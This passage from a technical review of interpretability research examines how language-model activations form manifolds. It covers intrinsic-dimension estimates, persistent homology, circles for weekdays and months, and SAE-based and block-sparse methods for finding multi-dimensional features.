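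The reversal occurred because the comparison measured variation within individual words for prepositions, but between different words for nouns. The first sample contained about 43 different prepositions, with about 230 activations each, so all 128 neighbours of an activation could belong to the same preposition. It contained more than 2,600 different nouns, with about four activations each, so nearly all the neighbours of a noun activation belonged to other nouns.

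By this argument, the estimate for a sample of N activations should start to switch from one kind of variation to the other when the number of different words reaches N/k. Osman and colleagues varied the number of nouns from 1 to 10,000 and found the switch where they expected it in all eight models. In the last layers, the clusters loosened, and for the most varied samples only 20 to 40 per cent of the relevant neighbours shared the same word.

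### Dimension from layer to layer

Researchers often plot the estimated dimension against network depth. Ansuini and colleagues found in 2019 that the dimension rises and then falls across the layers of image networks, as Osman and colleagues recount. Valeriani and colleagues (2023) and Cheng and colleagues (2025) reported a peak in the middle layers of language models. Cheng's group interpreted this peak as a phase in which the model integrates abstract linguistic information.

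More recent studies have found similar profiles and low estimates. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026), the TwoNN estimate peaked at about 19 to 22 in all six models tested, although their activations had between 768 and 2,048 coordinates. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports intrinsic dimensions typically between 5 and 38 for models with 768 to 4,096 coordinates. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) used 50,000 passages of 100 words each and again found a peak in the middle layers. It also found a second peak near the final layer in OLMo, Pythia and Qwen models.

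The middle peak is more reliable than the late one. Osman and colleagues found it at every scale, both within clusters and between them. They also saw a sharp late peak, but only in samples near the switching point, where the loosening of the clusters made the estimate switch between measuring variation within clusters and variation between them. The late peaks in other studies might have the same cause.

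Schulte and Rügamer have a more basic objection to these profiles. Nearly all network layers stretch distances by at most some fixed factor. Such a layer can bend a curve but can't turn it into a surface, so it can't raise the true dimension. Since the estimates do rise in the early layers, they conclude that the estimates don't track the true dimension, even allowing for a constant bias.

This argument has a gap for language models, because most of these studies use only the activation at the last position of a text. Attention brings information to that position from all the earlier ones, so the cloud of last-position activations can gain dimensions even though the activations of the whole text, taken together, cannot. Schulte and Rügamer also point out that a finite vocabulary allows only finitely many texts of a given length, so the activations are isolated points with a true dimension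 of zero. This is true of any finite set, and a dimension estimate of 20 can still describe how the activations are arranged over a range of distances.

In their measurements of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, the distances to near and more remote neighbours grew by similar amounts in the early layers. This pushes the ratios of those distances towards 1, which seems to affect the estimates. For example, if distances of 1 and 2 both grow by 8, their ratio falls from 2 to 1.11. The estimates also closely followed the entropy of the covariance spectrum, which measures how evenly the variance spreads over different directions. Much of the profile may therefore reflect linear spread, which the spectrum shows more directly.

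### Local PCA and persistent homology

Local PCA applies PCA only to a point and its neighbours, perhaps 50 of them. If a neighbourhood on a circle of radius 1 extends 0.5 along the curve each way, the variance at right angles to the curve is only about one sixtieth of the variance along it, so one component dominates. PCA on the whole circle would give two components with equal variance. Local PCA also gives the set's direction at each point, which TwoNN doesn't.

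The user has to decide which eigenvalues are small enough to ignore, and each neighbourhood must contain more points than the set has dimensions. *Lizard Brain*, a paper on data that are simple locally but complicated as a whole, classes these methods as "projective" estimators, which rely on rules of thumb such as looking for gaps in the eigenvalue spectrum.

None of these methods can tell a circle from a line, since both have dimension 1, but persistent homology can. It links every pair of points that are at most a distance ε apart, fills in each triangle whose three sides are all present, and does the same for higher-dimensional shapes. As ε grows, separate pieces join up, and loops appear and later fill in. Each piece or loop gets a bar that runs from the ε at which it appears to the ε at which it disappears. *Exposition and Interpretation of the Topology of Neural Networks* (2018) describes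 the usual rule that long bars indicate real structure and short ones are often noise.

The counts of pieces, loops and enclosed cavities are called Betti numbers. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) used them to distinguish discs, circles and tori (the surfaces of doughnuts) in networks trained on modular addition. Together with the two kinds of dimension, they separate most simple shapes:

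| Set | Flat dimensions | Intrinsic dimension | Pieces | Loops | Cavities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line segment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Loop with ten harmonics | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Disc | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sphere | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Torus | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Betti numbers alone do not determine the shape of a set of activations. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026), a study of how language models represent time horizons, infers a single open curve from one connected piece with no loops, but a disc also has one piece and no loops. *Doughnut or Mickey Mouse?* (2025) gives the example of a sphere with two circles attached, which has the same Betti numbers as a torus.

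A long bar also doesn't show that points fill the loop. Seven tight clusters spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, like the weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B, produce a long bar even though the gaps between them are empty. Neighbouring clusters are 0.87 apart, so a loop appears when ε reaches 0.87 and lasts until ε is 1.95, when every cluster links to every other. The gaps show up only in the number of pieces, which stays at seven until the loop appears.

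Random points also produce loops, so a loop count needs a baseline. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) followed the activations for 750 prompts while four models underwent further training. They repeated the calculation on 64 subsamples to see how much it depended on the choice of prompts, and compared the results with random points from a normal distribution with equal variance in every direction. Single summary numbers did not capture how the activations differed from the random points, but the way many such numbers changed together during training was informative.

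Evidence for a shape in activations can depend on the control used. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) looked for loops in a model's vectors for genes. In 11 of 12 layers, the loops exceeded what one control would produce, but none of 24 tests was significant against a stricter control that rewired the connections between neighbouring genes.

### Evidence against a single manifold

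Dimension estimators assume that the data lie on a manifold. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested this assumption on token embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to tokens before using any context. They counted the tokens within a distance r of a given token and plotted the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r. On a smooth manifold without sharp bends, the plot is a straight line whose slope is the dimension. A significant change of slope is evidence against a manifold at that token.

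They also tested a looser description, a fibre bundle, whose dimension is smaller at long distances than at short ones. Under this description, the slope can fall as r grows but cannot rise. This covers a low-dimensional set thickened by noise.

| Model | Tokens | Tokens that reject a manifold | Tokens that reject a fibre bundle (short / long distances) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 / 7 |
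| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 / 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 / 2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 / 0 |

The test rejects the manifold description for about one token in a thousand. That is enough to rule out a smooth manifold for the whole vocabulary, but it provides little evidence about whether the months lie on a circle. A rejection can also mean that the manifold bends sharply near a token. Because the test can only reject the manifold description, it cannot confirm that description for the other tokens.

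The variation in local dimension is a more serious problem for the layer profiles, because one number for the whole vocabulary would be an average over very different neighbourhoods. In Mistral, a quarter of tokens had a short-distance dimension of 9 or less, and another quarter had 220 or more. These figures are for embeddings, but activations in later layers also depend on context. Robinson and colleagues argue mathematically that context can't reliably remove such irregularities, but they did not measure later layers.

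### Averages and the arcs that PCA draws

With labelled texts, the simplest method is to average the activations for each value of a concept and plot the averages with PCA, as Gurnee and colleagues did for character counts. Averaging over 100 independent prompts shrinks unrelated variation to a tenth of its size. The averages for the months of the year can therefore form a clean circle even if individual activations for different months overlap. Checking individual activations from new prompts shows whether the circle describes them too.

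The choice of prompts can create a curve in the activations. If every prompt reads "In the year …" with a different number, only the number varies, and the activations of a model that responds smoothly to it will form a curve. This doesn't show that activations for dates lie near a curve in ordinary text, where much else also varies.

The arches that PCA produces from almost any smooth sequence can also mislead. An extreme case is a random walk in a space with very many dimensions. Each point is the previous one plus a random step, so the walk's only structure is that each point is close to the one before. For a long walk, the kth principal component is a cosine wave with k half-periods and accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61 per cent for the first component and 15 per cent for the second. Since cos 2x = 2cos²x − 1, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola.

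Shuffling the labels doesn't rule out a random walk, because the points of a random walk look far more regular in their original order than in a scrambled one. More specific predictions are harder to satisfy by accident. If the months lie on a loop, for example, December must be about as close to January as June is to July, whereas the ends of a random walk are usually far apart.

### Comparing candidate shapes

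Supervised multidimensional scaling (SMDS) replaces the judgement by eye with a score. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, start by converting each label to a number y, such as 0 for 1 January and 1 for 31 December. Each candidate shape then assigns an ideal distance to every pair of labels. With δ for |yᵢ − yⱼ|, some of the choices are

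- line: δ
- circle: 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ))
- clusters: 0 if the labels are equal, 1 if not.

On the line, the first and last days of the year are as far apart as possible, while on the circle they coincide. Ordinary multidimensional scaling turns the table of ideal distances into coordinates for each label. A regression with a small penalty on large weights then finds the linear map W that best carries the activations to those coordinates. The last step applies W to activations that the regression hasn't used and computes the stress,

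S = Σ (‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ²,

where xᵢ and xⱼ are activations, dᵢⱼ is their ideal distance, and the sums run over all pairs. Tiblias and colleagues report −log S, so higher scores are better. A map that sent every activation to the same point would score 0.

Their prompts describe three people who did something on different dates, then ask a question such as who did it first. To avoid prompts that differ in only one respect, they varied the names and the activities. On a measure of text similarity where 1 means identical, their prompts averaged 0.80 to 0.85, compared with 0.96 for the weekday and month prompts of *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. They tried seven shapes on eight models with between 2 and 70 billion parameters:

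| Subject of the question | Most common best shape | Models with this result | Best scores across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest date in the year | Circle | 7 of 8 | 2.1–3.3 |
| Season of a date | Clusters | 8 of 8 | 6.0–8.5 |
| Historical events, 1900–2000 | Semicircle | 6 of 8 | 1.1–2.6 |
| Length of an activity | Logarithmic line | 8 of 8 | 2.7–3.4 |
| Frequency of an activity | Logarithmic line | 8 of 8 | 3.4–3.9 |
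| Time of day | Circle | 7 of 8 | 1.1–1.5 |

Activations for the same dates formed a circle or clusters depending on the question, so the shape depends on the task and the position in the text as well as on the concept. The logarithmic lines are less informative because the researchers chose durations such as days, weeks, months and years, which are already spaced roughly logarithmically.

Scores for different shapes were often close. For dates in Llama-3.1-8B, the circle averaged 2.21 and the semicircle 2.04 over 500 random resamplings. Their order was stable across resamplings for these prompts, but that doesn't establish that the circle is a good description in absolute terms. With only two categories, such as warm and cold months, the method can't choose a shape, because two clusters have a single distance between them, which nearly every shape can match. Six of the seven shapes received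 identical scores in this case.

As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels. In the 2025 version of their paper, this lowered the score for dates by 0.9 to 2.1 in three models, but in one model the score for time of day fell by only 0.07. The circle for time of day is therefore poorly supported in that model, even though it did best in the comparison.

Shuffling the labels of individual prompts cannot rule out that a fitted linear map created the circle it appears to find. Suppose a model represented the seven weekdays along seven perpendicular directions, with no order among them. A linear map could still send those directions to a circle, a line or any other arrangement, and the fit would hold for new prompts about the same days. Shuffling labels from prompt to prompt would ruin the fit, so the circle would pass the test even though the model had not arranged the days in a circle.

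Two stricter controls would detect the error. One is to leave some days out when fitting the map, then check whether the map places them correctly. The other is to fit the map to a scrambled order of the days, using the same scrambled order in every prompt. If the scrambled circle fits as well as the real one, the shape came from the map. Tiblias and colleagues fitted their map to up to 500 activations for the 365 dates, so some of the dates in each test were probably missing from the fitting data, but all twelve month names were in it.

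They also checked whether the models use these subspaces. Adding noise to two dimensions of Llama-3.2-3B's activations at the date reduced its accuracy, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. But a well-formed shape doesn't guarantee a right answer. Qwen2.5-3B had the best circle for dates but chose the right person 36 per cent of the time, when guessing among three people would give 33 per cent.

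### Separating correlation from curvature

Two artificial datasets help separate the effects of correlation and curvature. Shuffling each coordinate independently across the activations produces the first, which keeps each coordinate's variance but removes the correlations between coordinates. The second consists of random points from a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix as the activations, which keeps the correlations but removes any curvature.

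The twelve cosine features for the months show what to expect. If each feature has its own coordinate, then with enough data the measurements give:

| Data | Participation ratio | Intrinsic dimension | Long-lived loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Normal points with the same covariance | 2 | 2 | No |
| Coordinates shuffled | 12 | 12 | No |

Correlation reduces the dimension from twelve to two, and the curve reduces it from two to one. A low estimate could reflect either effect, so TwoNN and persistent homology provide evidence about correlation only when researchers compare the activations with such copies.

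The shuffled copy depends on the choice of coordinates. Points of the form (t, t) lie on a diagonal line, and shuffling their coordinates spreads them over a square. If the line is first rotated onto the first axis, shuffling leaves the set of points unchanged. A model's coordinates have no special connection to its features, so the size of the drop isn't a direct measure of how strongly the features correlate.

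The covariance of the activations is WΣWᵀ, where the columns of W are the feature vectors and Σ is the covariance of the features, so overlapping feature vectors make coordinates correlate even if the features are independent. To isolate the effect of the features' correlations, one can keep the model and therefore W fixed while changing Σ through the choice of texts, for example by comparing ordinary passages with prompts that combine months, weather and holidays at random. If the activations spread into more dimensions on the random prompts, the way features occur together in ordinary text was keeping them in fewer. This test covers only correlations in the input texts, not how correlations in the training data shaped W.

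## Finding manifolds without knowing the concept in advance

*Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* uses labels to compare candidate shapes for a concept chosen in advance. A language model may also arrange its activations along curves for concepts that nobody has thought to test. These curves are hard to see in activations from ordinary text because each activation is a sum of many contributions. At the word "Tuesday", the activation also reflects the topic, grammar and tone of the passage, and variation in these can hide the circle formed by the weekdays. A search without labels therefore has to separate the contributions before examining their shapes.

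Some researchers start from a trained SAE and look for groups of related latents. Others replace the SAE with a model whose basic unit is a subspace or a region instead of a single direction.

### Clustering dictionary vectors

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched SAE dictionaries for features with more than one dimension. (This is the published version of the 2024 paper *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*.) The inputs are a trained SAE and a large sample of activations, and the simplest version of the procedure has four steps:

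1. Compute the cosine similarity between every pair of dictionary vectors.
2. Link each pair whose similarity exceeds a threshold, and treat every connected set of latents as a cluster.
3. For each cluster, set all the other latents to zero and rebuild the activations from those that remain. Skip any input on which no latent in the cluster is active.
4. Apply PCA to the rebuilt activations and examine the result, either by eye or with a statistical test.

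Engels and colleagues expect the sparsity penalty to make an SAE represent a circle with many latents, each pointing towards one part of it. A few latents spanning the circle's plane could also represent it, but several of them would have to be active at most points. With twelve evenly spaced latents, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.87, so step 2 can join them all into one cluster through a chain of neighbours, even though opposite latents have a similarity of −1. With only four, neighbours are perpendicular and step 2 splits the circle into four clusters. The method therefore depends on the SAE having assigned enough latents to the feature.

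### Testing whether a cluster is one feature

A cluster that fills two dimensions may contain two ordinary features. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates divides it into two parts, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

- **Separable:** a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b).
- **Mixture:** the inputs divide into two groups whose points don't overlap, and b is always zero in one of the groups.

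A place's latitude and longitude might be separable. Dog breeds would be a mixture if each breed had its own direction, since only one of those directions is active at a time.

Two normal variables are always separable, however strongly they correlate, because rotating them onto their principal components makes them independent. A cluster can therefore pass the separability test only if its parts depend on each other in a way the covariance matrix doesn't describe.

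Real clusters rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues turned both into scores. The separability index is

S = min I(a; b),

where the minimum is over all rotations and I is the mutual information, the number of bits that one part reveals about the other. A value near 0 means that the feature is nearly separable. The mixture index is

M = max P( |v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²] ),

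where f is the feature's value, a list of numbers, and the maximum is over all directions v and shifts c. With ε = 0.1, M is the largest share of points that fit into one thin, flat band. By this formula a normal cloud scores about 0.08 and an evenly filled circle about 0.22.

The weekday cluster in GPT-2 small had an S of 0.95 bits and an M of 0.475, so nearly half of its points fit into one band. These scores are far from those of an ideal circle, but most other clusters looked more reducible on both.

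### Circles of days, months and years

The search covered SAEs for GPT-2 small and for three layers of Mistral 7B. Days and months formed circles in calendar order in both models, as did the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component reflected how strongly the cluster was active, and the circle widened as that activity increased, so the whole shape was closer to a cone.

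Engels and colleagues found these circles by eye and then checked where the tests would have ranked them. Among 1,000 clusters in GPT-2, ranked by (1 − M) × S, the days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. Another way of combining the scores put the months 105th, so someone working down the list might have missed them. The researchers found few other clusters they could interpret, and they couldn't tell whether the models have few such features or the method misses them.

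They then tested whether models use the circles to answer questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B correctly answered 143 of 144 month questions and 29 of 49 weekday questions, and Mistral 7B correctly answered 125 and 31. GPT-2 has the circles but correctly answered only 10 month questions and 8 weekday questions.

The researchers took activations at the token for the starting day and fitted a linear map from their top five principal components to a circle. They then moved each activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts, to remove any other information about the original day. In early layers, this shifted the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

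That map was fitted with labels, so a further experiment used the SAE plane that clustering had found in layer 8 of Mistral, although labels were still needed to place the days within it. The researchers subtracted the score for the intended new answer from the score for the original one, so a more negative number means a stronger effect. In layer 8, the SAE plane was slightly less effective than the labelled map, at −2.01 compared with −2.58. When both were applied to layer 6, the SAE plane worked better, at −2.32, while the labelled map gave 0.03, which favours neither answer.

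Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, and the model's answer depended mainly on the angle. Gupta and colleagues found a related pattern in Llama-3.1-8B when they measured how much small changes to an early activation affected a late layer. The model was least sensitive in seven regions, one for each day of the week, extending outwards like the spokes of a wheel.

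If the weekdays are seven separate states, they do not meet the strict definition of an irreducible feature. A line through any two of seven isolated points in a plane misses the other five, which makes the set a mixture. The weekdays then count as multi-dimensional only as a matter of degree, compared with other clusters.

The method can also misclassify a ring of ordinary features, such as the ring of months in Prieto and colleagues' bag-of-words autoencoders, as a single feature. If most passages mention only one month, activations rebuilt from the twelve month directions would fall at twelve points around a circle, just as they would if the months were one two-dimensional feature.

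### Couplings between latents

Two latents can represent the same manifold without pointing in similar directions. They may be perpendicular and together span its plane, or they may cover distant patches of a curve. Bhalla and colleagues therefore group latents by when they are active. They record each latent as sᵢ = 1 when it is active and −1 when it isn't, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

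p(s) ∝ exp( Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢ sᵢ ).

The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j tend to be active together, and negative if they tend to exclude each other, once the model has allowed for all the other latents. Rearranging the formula gives the probability that one latent is active when the state of every other latent is known:

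P(sᵢ = 1 | the rest) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2hᵢ − 2 Σⱼ≠ᵢ Jᵢⱼ sⱼ)).

When Jᵢⱼ is zero, latent j drops out of this expression, so knowing its state doesn't help predict latent i once the states of the other latents are known. The expression also makes the model practical to fit. Computing p(s) requires a sum over every possible pattern of active latents, whereas fitting the conditional probabilities takes one logistic regression per latent.

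Couplings separate direct from indirect dependence. For example, in a chain of three latents, a and b have a coupling of 1, as do b and c, while a and c have none, and every h is zero. The correlation is 0.76 between a and b and 0.58 between a and c, although a and c are connected only through b. A table of correlations would link every pair, but with enough data the Ising fit would return a coupling near zero for a and c.

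This works only if b is in the dictionary. A fit to a and c alone would give them a coupling of 0.66. So a topic or season that no latent represents can still couple latents for different concepts.

Bhalla and colleagues group latents by the absolute values of their couplings, so strong exclusion counts as much as strong agreement. Latents for Monday and Tuesday, for example, are rarely active on the same token because they are alternatives within one concept. (The signs of the couplings indicate whether a group of latents shares the whole manifold or divides it into patches.) A standard algorithm then splits the network of couplings into densely connected communities. Finally, the researchers apply PCA to the latents' values in each community and look for a sharp drop in the spectrum.

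This last check can miss a manifold that the SAE has divided cleanly. If seven latents are each active on exactly one day, with equal strength and frequency, the covariance matrix of their values has six equal nonzero eigenvalues whether or not the dictionary vectors form a circle. Seeing the shape therefore requires the dictionary vectors too. Bhalla and colleagues compared several ways of viewing a group of latents and found that projecting activations onto the span of the group's dictionary vectors showed the shape best.

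### Five ways to measure similarity

Bhalla and colleagues first tested the couplings on artificial activations with known manifolds. They placed 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres and tori, in a 128-dimensional space and made each sample by adding together points from four of them. The couplings sorted the latents into groups that matched the true manifolds, most clearly when the SAE kept about 8 to 16 latents active. Because the four manifolds in each sample were chosen at random, the test couldn't show whether the method separates manifolds that tend to occur together.

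For a comparison on real activations, the researchers took three concepts they had already studied in Llama-3.1-8B: colours, days and temperature. They selected the three most relevant latents for each and measured the similarity of all nine in five ways:

- the cosine similarity of their dictionary vectors
- the probability that one is active given that the other is
- the correlation between their values
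- pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two latents are active together with how often chance would predict
- the Ising coupling.

Ising couplings and conditional probabilities separated the three concepts most clearly, while cosine similarity and correlation failed to do so. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that latents belong to the same manifold because of how they activate together rather than the directions of their vectors.

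Nine latents are a small sample, and the simpler conditional probabilities did about as well as the Ising model, so this comparison doesn't show that removing indirect dependence helps. The result is also consistent with the circles that Engels and colleagues found using cosine similarity, because three latents picked from a large cluster can point in different directions even if a chain of similar latents connects them.

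The researchers then applied the whole procedure to an SAE with 32,768 latents, trained on layer 19 of the same model. The procedure recovered separate communities for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found one they hadn't looked for, for uncertainty in scientific writing, which follows the degree of measurement error and imprecision. The other three could be compared with labelled examples, but the uncertainty manifold was identified only after the search found it. It is best treated as a hypothesis until someone tests it on new texts with known levels of uncertainty.

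Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of analysis a workaround, because many latents respond to more than one concept, which blurs the couplings. In *Can SAEs capture neural geometry*, Goodfire, the company where much of this research takes place, reports clear success with the search in Llama but doubts that processing SAE directions afterwards is the most efficient approach.

### Sparsity over blocks

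Another approach is to build groups into the model from the start. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each activation is a sum of points from a few low-dimensional manifolds. Explaining an activation then means identifying which manifolds are present and the point on each. An ordinary sparsity penalty increases with every active direction, so it penalizes a point on a plane more than a point on a line. The paper instead uses a penalty that depends only on the number of manifolds present.

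Their block-sparse featurizer divides the dictionary into blocks of b vectors. If D_g holds the vectors of block g and z_g holds its b coefficients, the objective is

½ ‖x − Σ_g z_g D_g‖² + λ · (number of blocks with z_g ≠ 0).

This is close to an ordinary SAE when b = 1. With b = 3, a block can represent any point in a three-dimensional subspace while counting as only one active unit.

The objective follows from a simple probability model. Suppose each block is active with probability π, independently of the others, and an active block's coefficients are spread evenly over a ball of radius R. An inactive block then contributes log(1 − π) to the log probability, and an active one contributes log π − log V, where V is the volume of the ball. Turning a block on therefore costs log((1 − π)V/π). If the reconstruction has normal noise with variance σ², multiplying through by σ² gives the objective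 above with

λ = σ² log((1 − π)V/π).

The penalty is therefore larger for rarer blocks. It doesn't depend on the choice of axes within a block, since rotating them changes neither the subspace nor whether the block is active, so the individual vectors in a block have no meaning of their own. To interpret a block, Fel and colleagues use the length of z_g as the strength of the concept and apply PCA to the block's contributions to see how the concept varies.

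Finding the best set of blocks exactly is intractable in general, so they tried three approximations. None uses a ReLU, because it would make the coefficients non-negative, and non-negative combinations of two perpendicular vectors cover only a quarter of their plane.

- The vanilla version computes coefficients with a free linear encoder and keeps the k blocks with the largest norms.
- The Grassmannian version also keeps the k largest, but requires the vectors in each block to be perpendicular and uses the same vectors for encoding and decoding.
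- The group lasso version multiplies each block by max(1 − θ/‖z_g‖, 0), where θ is a learned threshold. With θ = 1, the block (3, 4), which has norm 5, shrinks to (2.4, 3.2), and any block with a norm of 1 or less becomes zero.

### Recovering known manifolds

Fel and colleagues tested these models on artificial data with 128 known factors in 128 dimensions. Half the factors were line segments, and half were curved or two-dimensional sets such as circles, discs and spheres. Each sample was the sum of four factors. For each factor, they found the block whose activity best predicted the factor's presence and measured how much of the factor's variance that block alone reconstructed. They gave the SAE as many latents per factor as the factor had flat dimensions.

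| Model | Average R² per factor |
|---|---|
| Least squares with the true subspaces | 0.99 |
| The three block-sparse featurizers | 0.93–0.97 |
| Mixture of regions, with subspaces added together | 0.88 |
| SMixAE, modified | 0.85 |
| SMixAE, original | 0.71 |
| Ordinary SAE | 0.53 |
| Mixture of regions, original | 0.38 |

The block-sparse models solve the problem they were designed for, but the data followed their assumptions exactly, and the factors again occurred together only by chance. When concepts do co-occur, the objective favors putting them in the same block. Suppose one feature is active on a share p of inputs, another on a share q, and both on a share r. Two separate blocks have an average penalty of λ(p + q), while a single block with room for both has an average penalty of λ(p + q − r), because the penalty applies only once when both are active.

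Features for "December" and "Christmas" could therefore end up in one block just because they occur together. The limited number of dimensions in each block counteracts this, because merging features uses up dimensions that another feature might need.

### Blocks in vision models

Most of the evidence from trained networks concerns images. In DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model from Meta, larger blocks always improved the reconstruction, so Fel and colleagues couldn't use reconstruction error to choose the block size. They instead estimated how many bits were needed to transmit an activation at a fixed accuracy, counting the bits for which blocks were active, their coefficients, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary.

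Blocks save bits mainly in specifying which units are active. Identifying 16 active blocks out of 8,192 takes about 164 bits. If each block has four vectors, identifying the same 64 vectors individually out of 32,768 takes about 664 bits. Larger blocks need more coefficients, which eventually cancels the saving.

The Grassmannian version gave the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four dimensions. The vanilla version did best with one to three, so in some settings a single direction was as good as a block. When blocks could have up to 16 dimensions, they still used only about three on average. A block may contain several features that occur together, so the average concept doesn't necessarily have three dimensions.

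Block-sparse featurizers also helped explain curve detectors, which had prompted Olah and Batson's toy model. In the image classifier InceptionV1, SAE latents divide up curve orientations much as the neurons do, but a single 16-dimensional block responded to all of them. As the orientation turned through a full circle, waves with one, two and three cycles accounted for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the block's variance. To check for an artefact, the researchers replaced everything but the first wave with noise of equal strength, and the second and third waves each fell to 0.04 per cent. The curve orientations thus form a loop with harmonics, much like the months in word vectors.

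Fel and colleagues looked for physical variables by rendering twelve three-dimensional models while moving a simulated sun. One block in DINOv3 varied with the amount of light reaching the object and another with the amount of shadow, whichever object was in the scene. Training the blocks required no labels, but the researchers identified these two by comparing all the blocks with the known lighting.

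The best block identified the image's class more accurately than the best SAE latent, but labels also affect this comparison. For each class, the researchers used labels to fit the best direction within each block. A latent has only one direction, so blocks had more freedom to match the labels.

A block-sparse featurizer trained on SDXL, an image generator, had a block for pretzels. Varying that block's contribution changed the images, but they still showed pretzels, so the position within a block affects the output and doesn't just describe the activations.

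These results may not carry over to text. Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity would be a poor fit if applied directly to language, much as an SAE is a poor fit for a sum of manifolds. They suggest that representations that are hierarchical or develop over time may need other units.

### Experts and quadratic latents

Francel's SMixAE (2026), designed for language models, also gives each unit several dimensions. As Fel and colleagues describe it, the encoder divides its output, a long list of numbers, among small "experts". Each expert compresses its share to a few coordinates, and only the experts with the largest norms contribute to the reconstruction. An expert can therefore represent a position as well as a strength.

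The encoder uses a variant of the ReLU that shrinks negative numbers, and it chooses the experts across a whole batch of activations. When Fel and colleagues removed the ReLU and chose the experts separately for each activation, recovery on the artificial data rose from 0.71 to 0.85. Francel had noted that SMixAE did poorly on this kind of data. The score is weak evidence of how well SMixAE works on language, where the true manifolds are unknown.

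Dooms and Gauderis, in *Finding Manifolds with Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025), keep latents that are single numbers but make them quadratic. A bilinear latent multiplies two linear readouts of the activation, (u · x)(v · x), and sums of such products can describe curved sets. For example, if a circle of radius r is centred on the origin in the plane of two perpendicular unit vectors u and v, then

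(u · x)² + (v · x)² = r²

at every point on it. This quantity is the same all the way round the circle, so it can register that the concept is present without depending on its value. It is also the squared length that a block-sparse featurizer would use to decide whether a block for that plane is active. A separate readout is needed to recover the position on the circle. The equation also can't tell a filled circle from a few points on it, so gaps like those between the weekdays would go unnoticed.

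### Dividing activation space into regions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, start from the activations themselves and divide them into overlapping regions. Their tool is a mixture of factor analysers, an older statistical model that treats an activation in region k as

x = μ_k + W_k z + noise.

Here μ_k is the centre of the region and z is a short list of independent normal variables. The noise is independent in each coordinate, so the few variables in z account for all the correlations within a region. The model can approximate a curve with a series of flat pieces.

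Training first clusters the activations and uses the cluster averages as the initial centres. It then adjusts the centres, directions and noise to make the observed activations as probable as possible. For a new activation, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it came from each region.

Shafran and colleagues fitted about 1,000 to 32,000 regions, each with ten directions, to 100 million activations from layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts, while others covered a theme, such as film genres. Broader concepts, such as emotions, often spread over several neighbouring regions. Most of Gemma's regions grouped activations by token, while most of Llama's grouped them by meaning.

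In most settings, moving an activation towards a region's centre steered the model's output better than using SAE latents did. But good steering doesn't show that the region corresponds to one concept, since the centre combines everything the region's activations have in common.

The model assumes that each activation comes from one region, even when the activation combines several concepts. If two independent circles each need 12 patches, a sum can cover both with 24, but a mixture needs a region for every combination, or 144. This explains the low score on the artificial data, which rose from 0.38 to 0.88 when Fel and colleagues kept the learned subspaces but let several contribute at once. Bhalla and colleagues found a similar weakness in real activations. In layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, their mixture explained about 55 per cent of the variance, compared with at least 84 per cent for their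 SAEs.

*Through the LENS* (2026) extends the method to models that process both images and text. Image and text activations tend to occupy separate parts of the space, so the method has to identify regions where they mix.

### Related concepts or one manifold

The methods make different mistakes when concepts merely occur together:

| Method | Main assumption | Tested on known manifolds? | Possible error when concepts co-occur |
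|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering dictionary vectors | Latents for one manifold form a chain of similar directions | Yes, on toy data | Training may give related features similar vectors, which then form one cluster |
| Ising couplings | Latents for one manifold depend on each other directly | Yes, with independent manifolds | Direct associations remain, as do those from variables the dictionary lacks |
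| Block-sparse featurizers | Activations are sums of points from a few subspaces | Yes, with independent factors | Features that are often active together may share a block |
| SMixAE | Each expert represents one low-dimensional concept | Yes, with independent factors | Features that are often active together may share an expert |
| Mixture of regions | Each activation comes from one region | Yes, with independent factors | A common combination of concepts gets its own region |

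The Ising method has this problem even though it allows for other latents. "December" and "Christmas" are directly associated, so their latents could keep a positive coupling even if the dictionary represented every other concept perfectly. Tests on artificial data in which some manifolds tend to occur together would show how serious these errors are.

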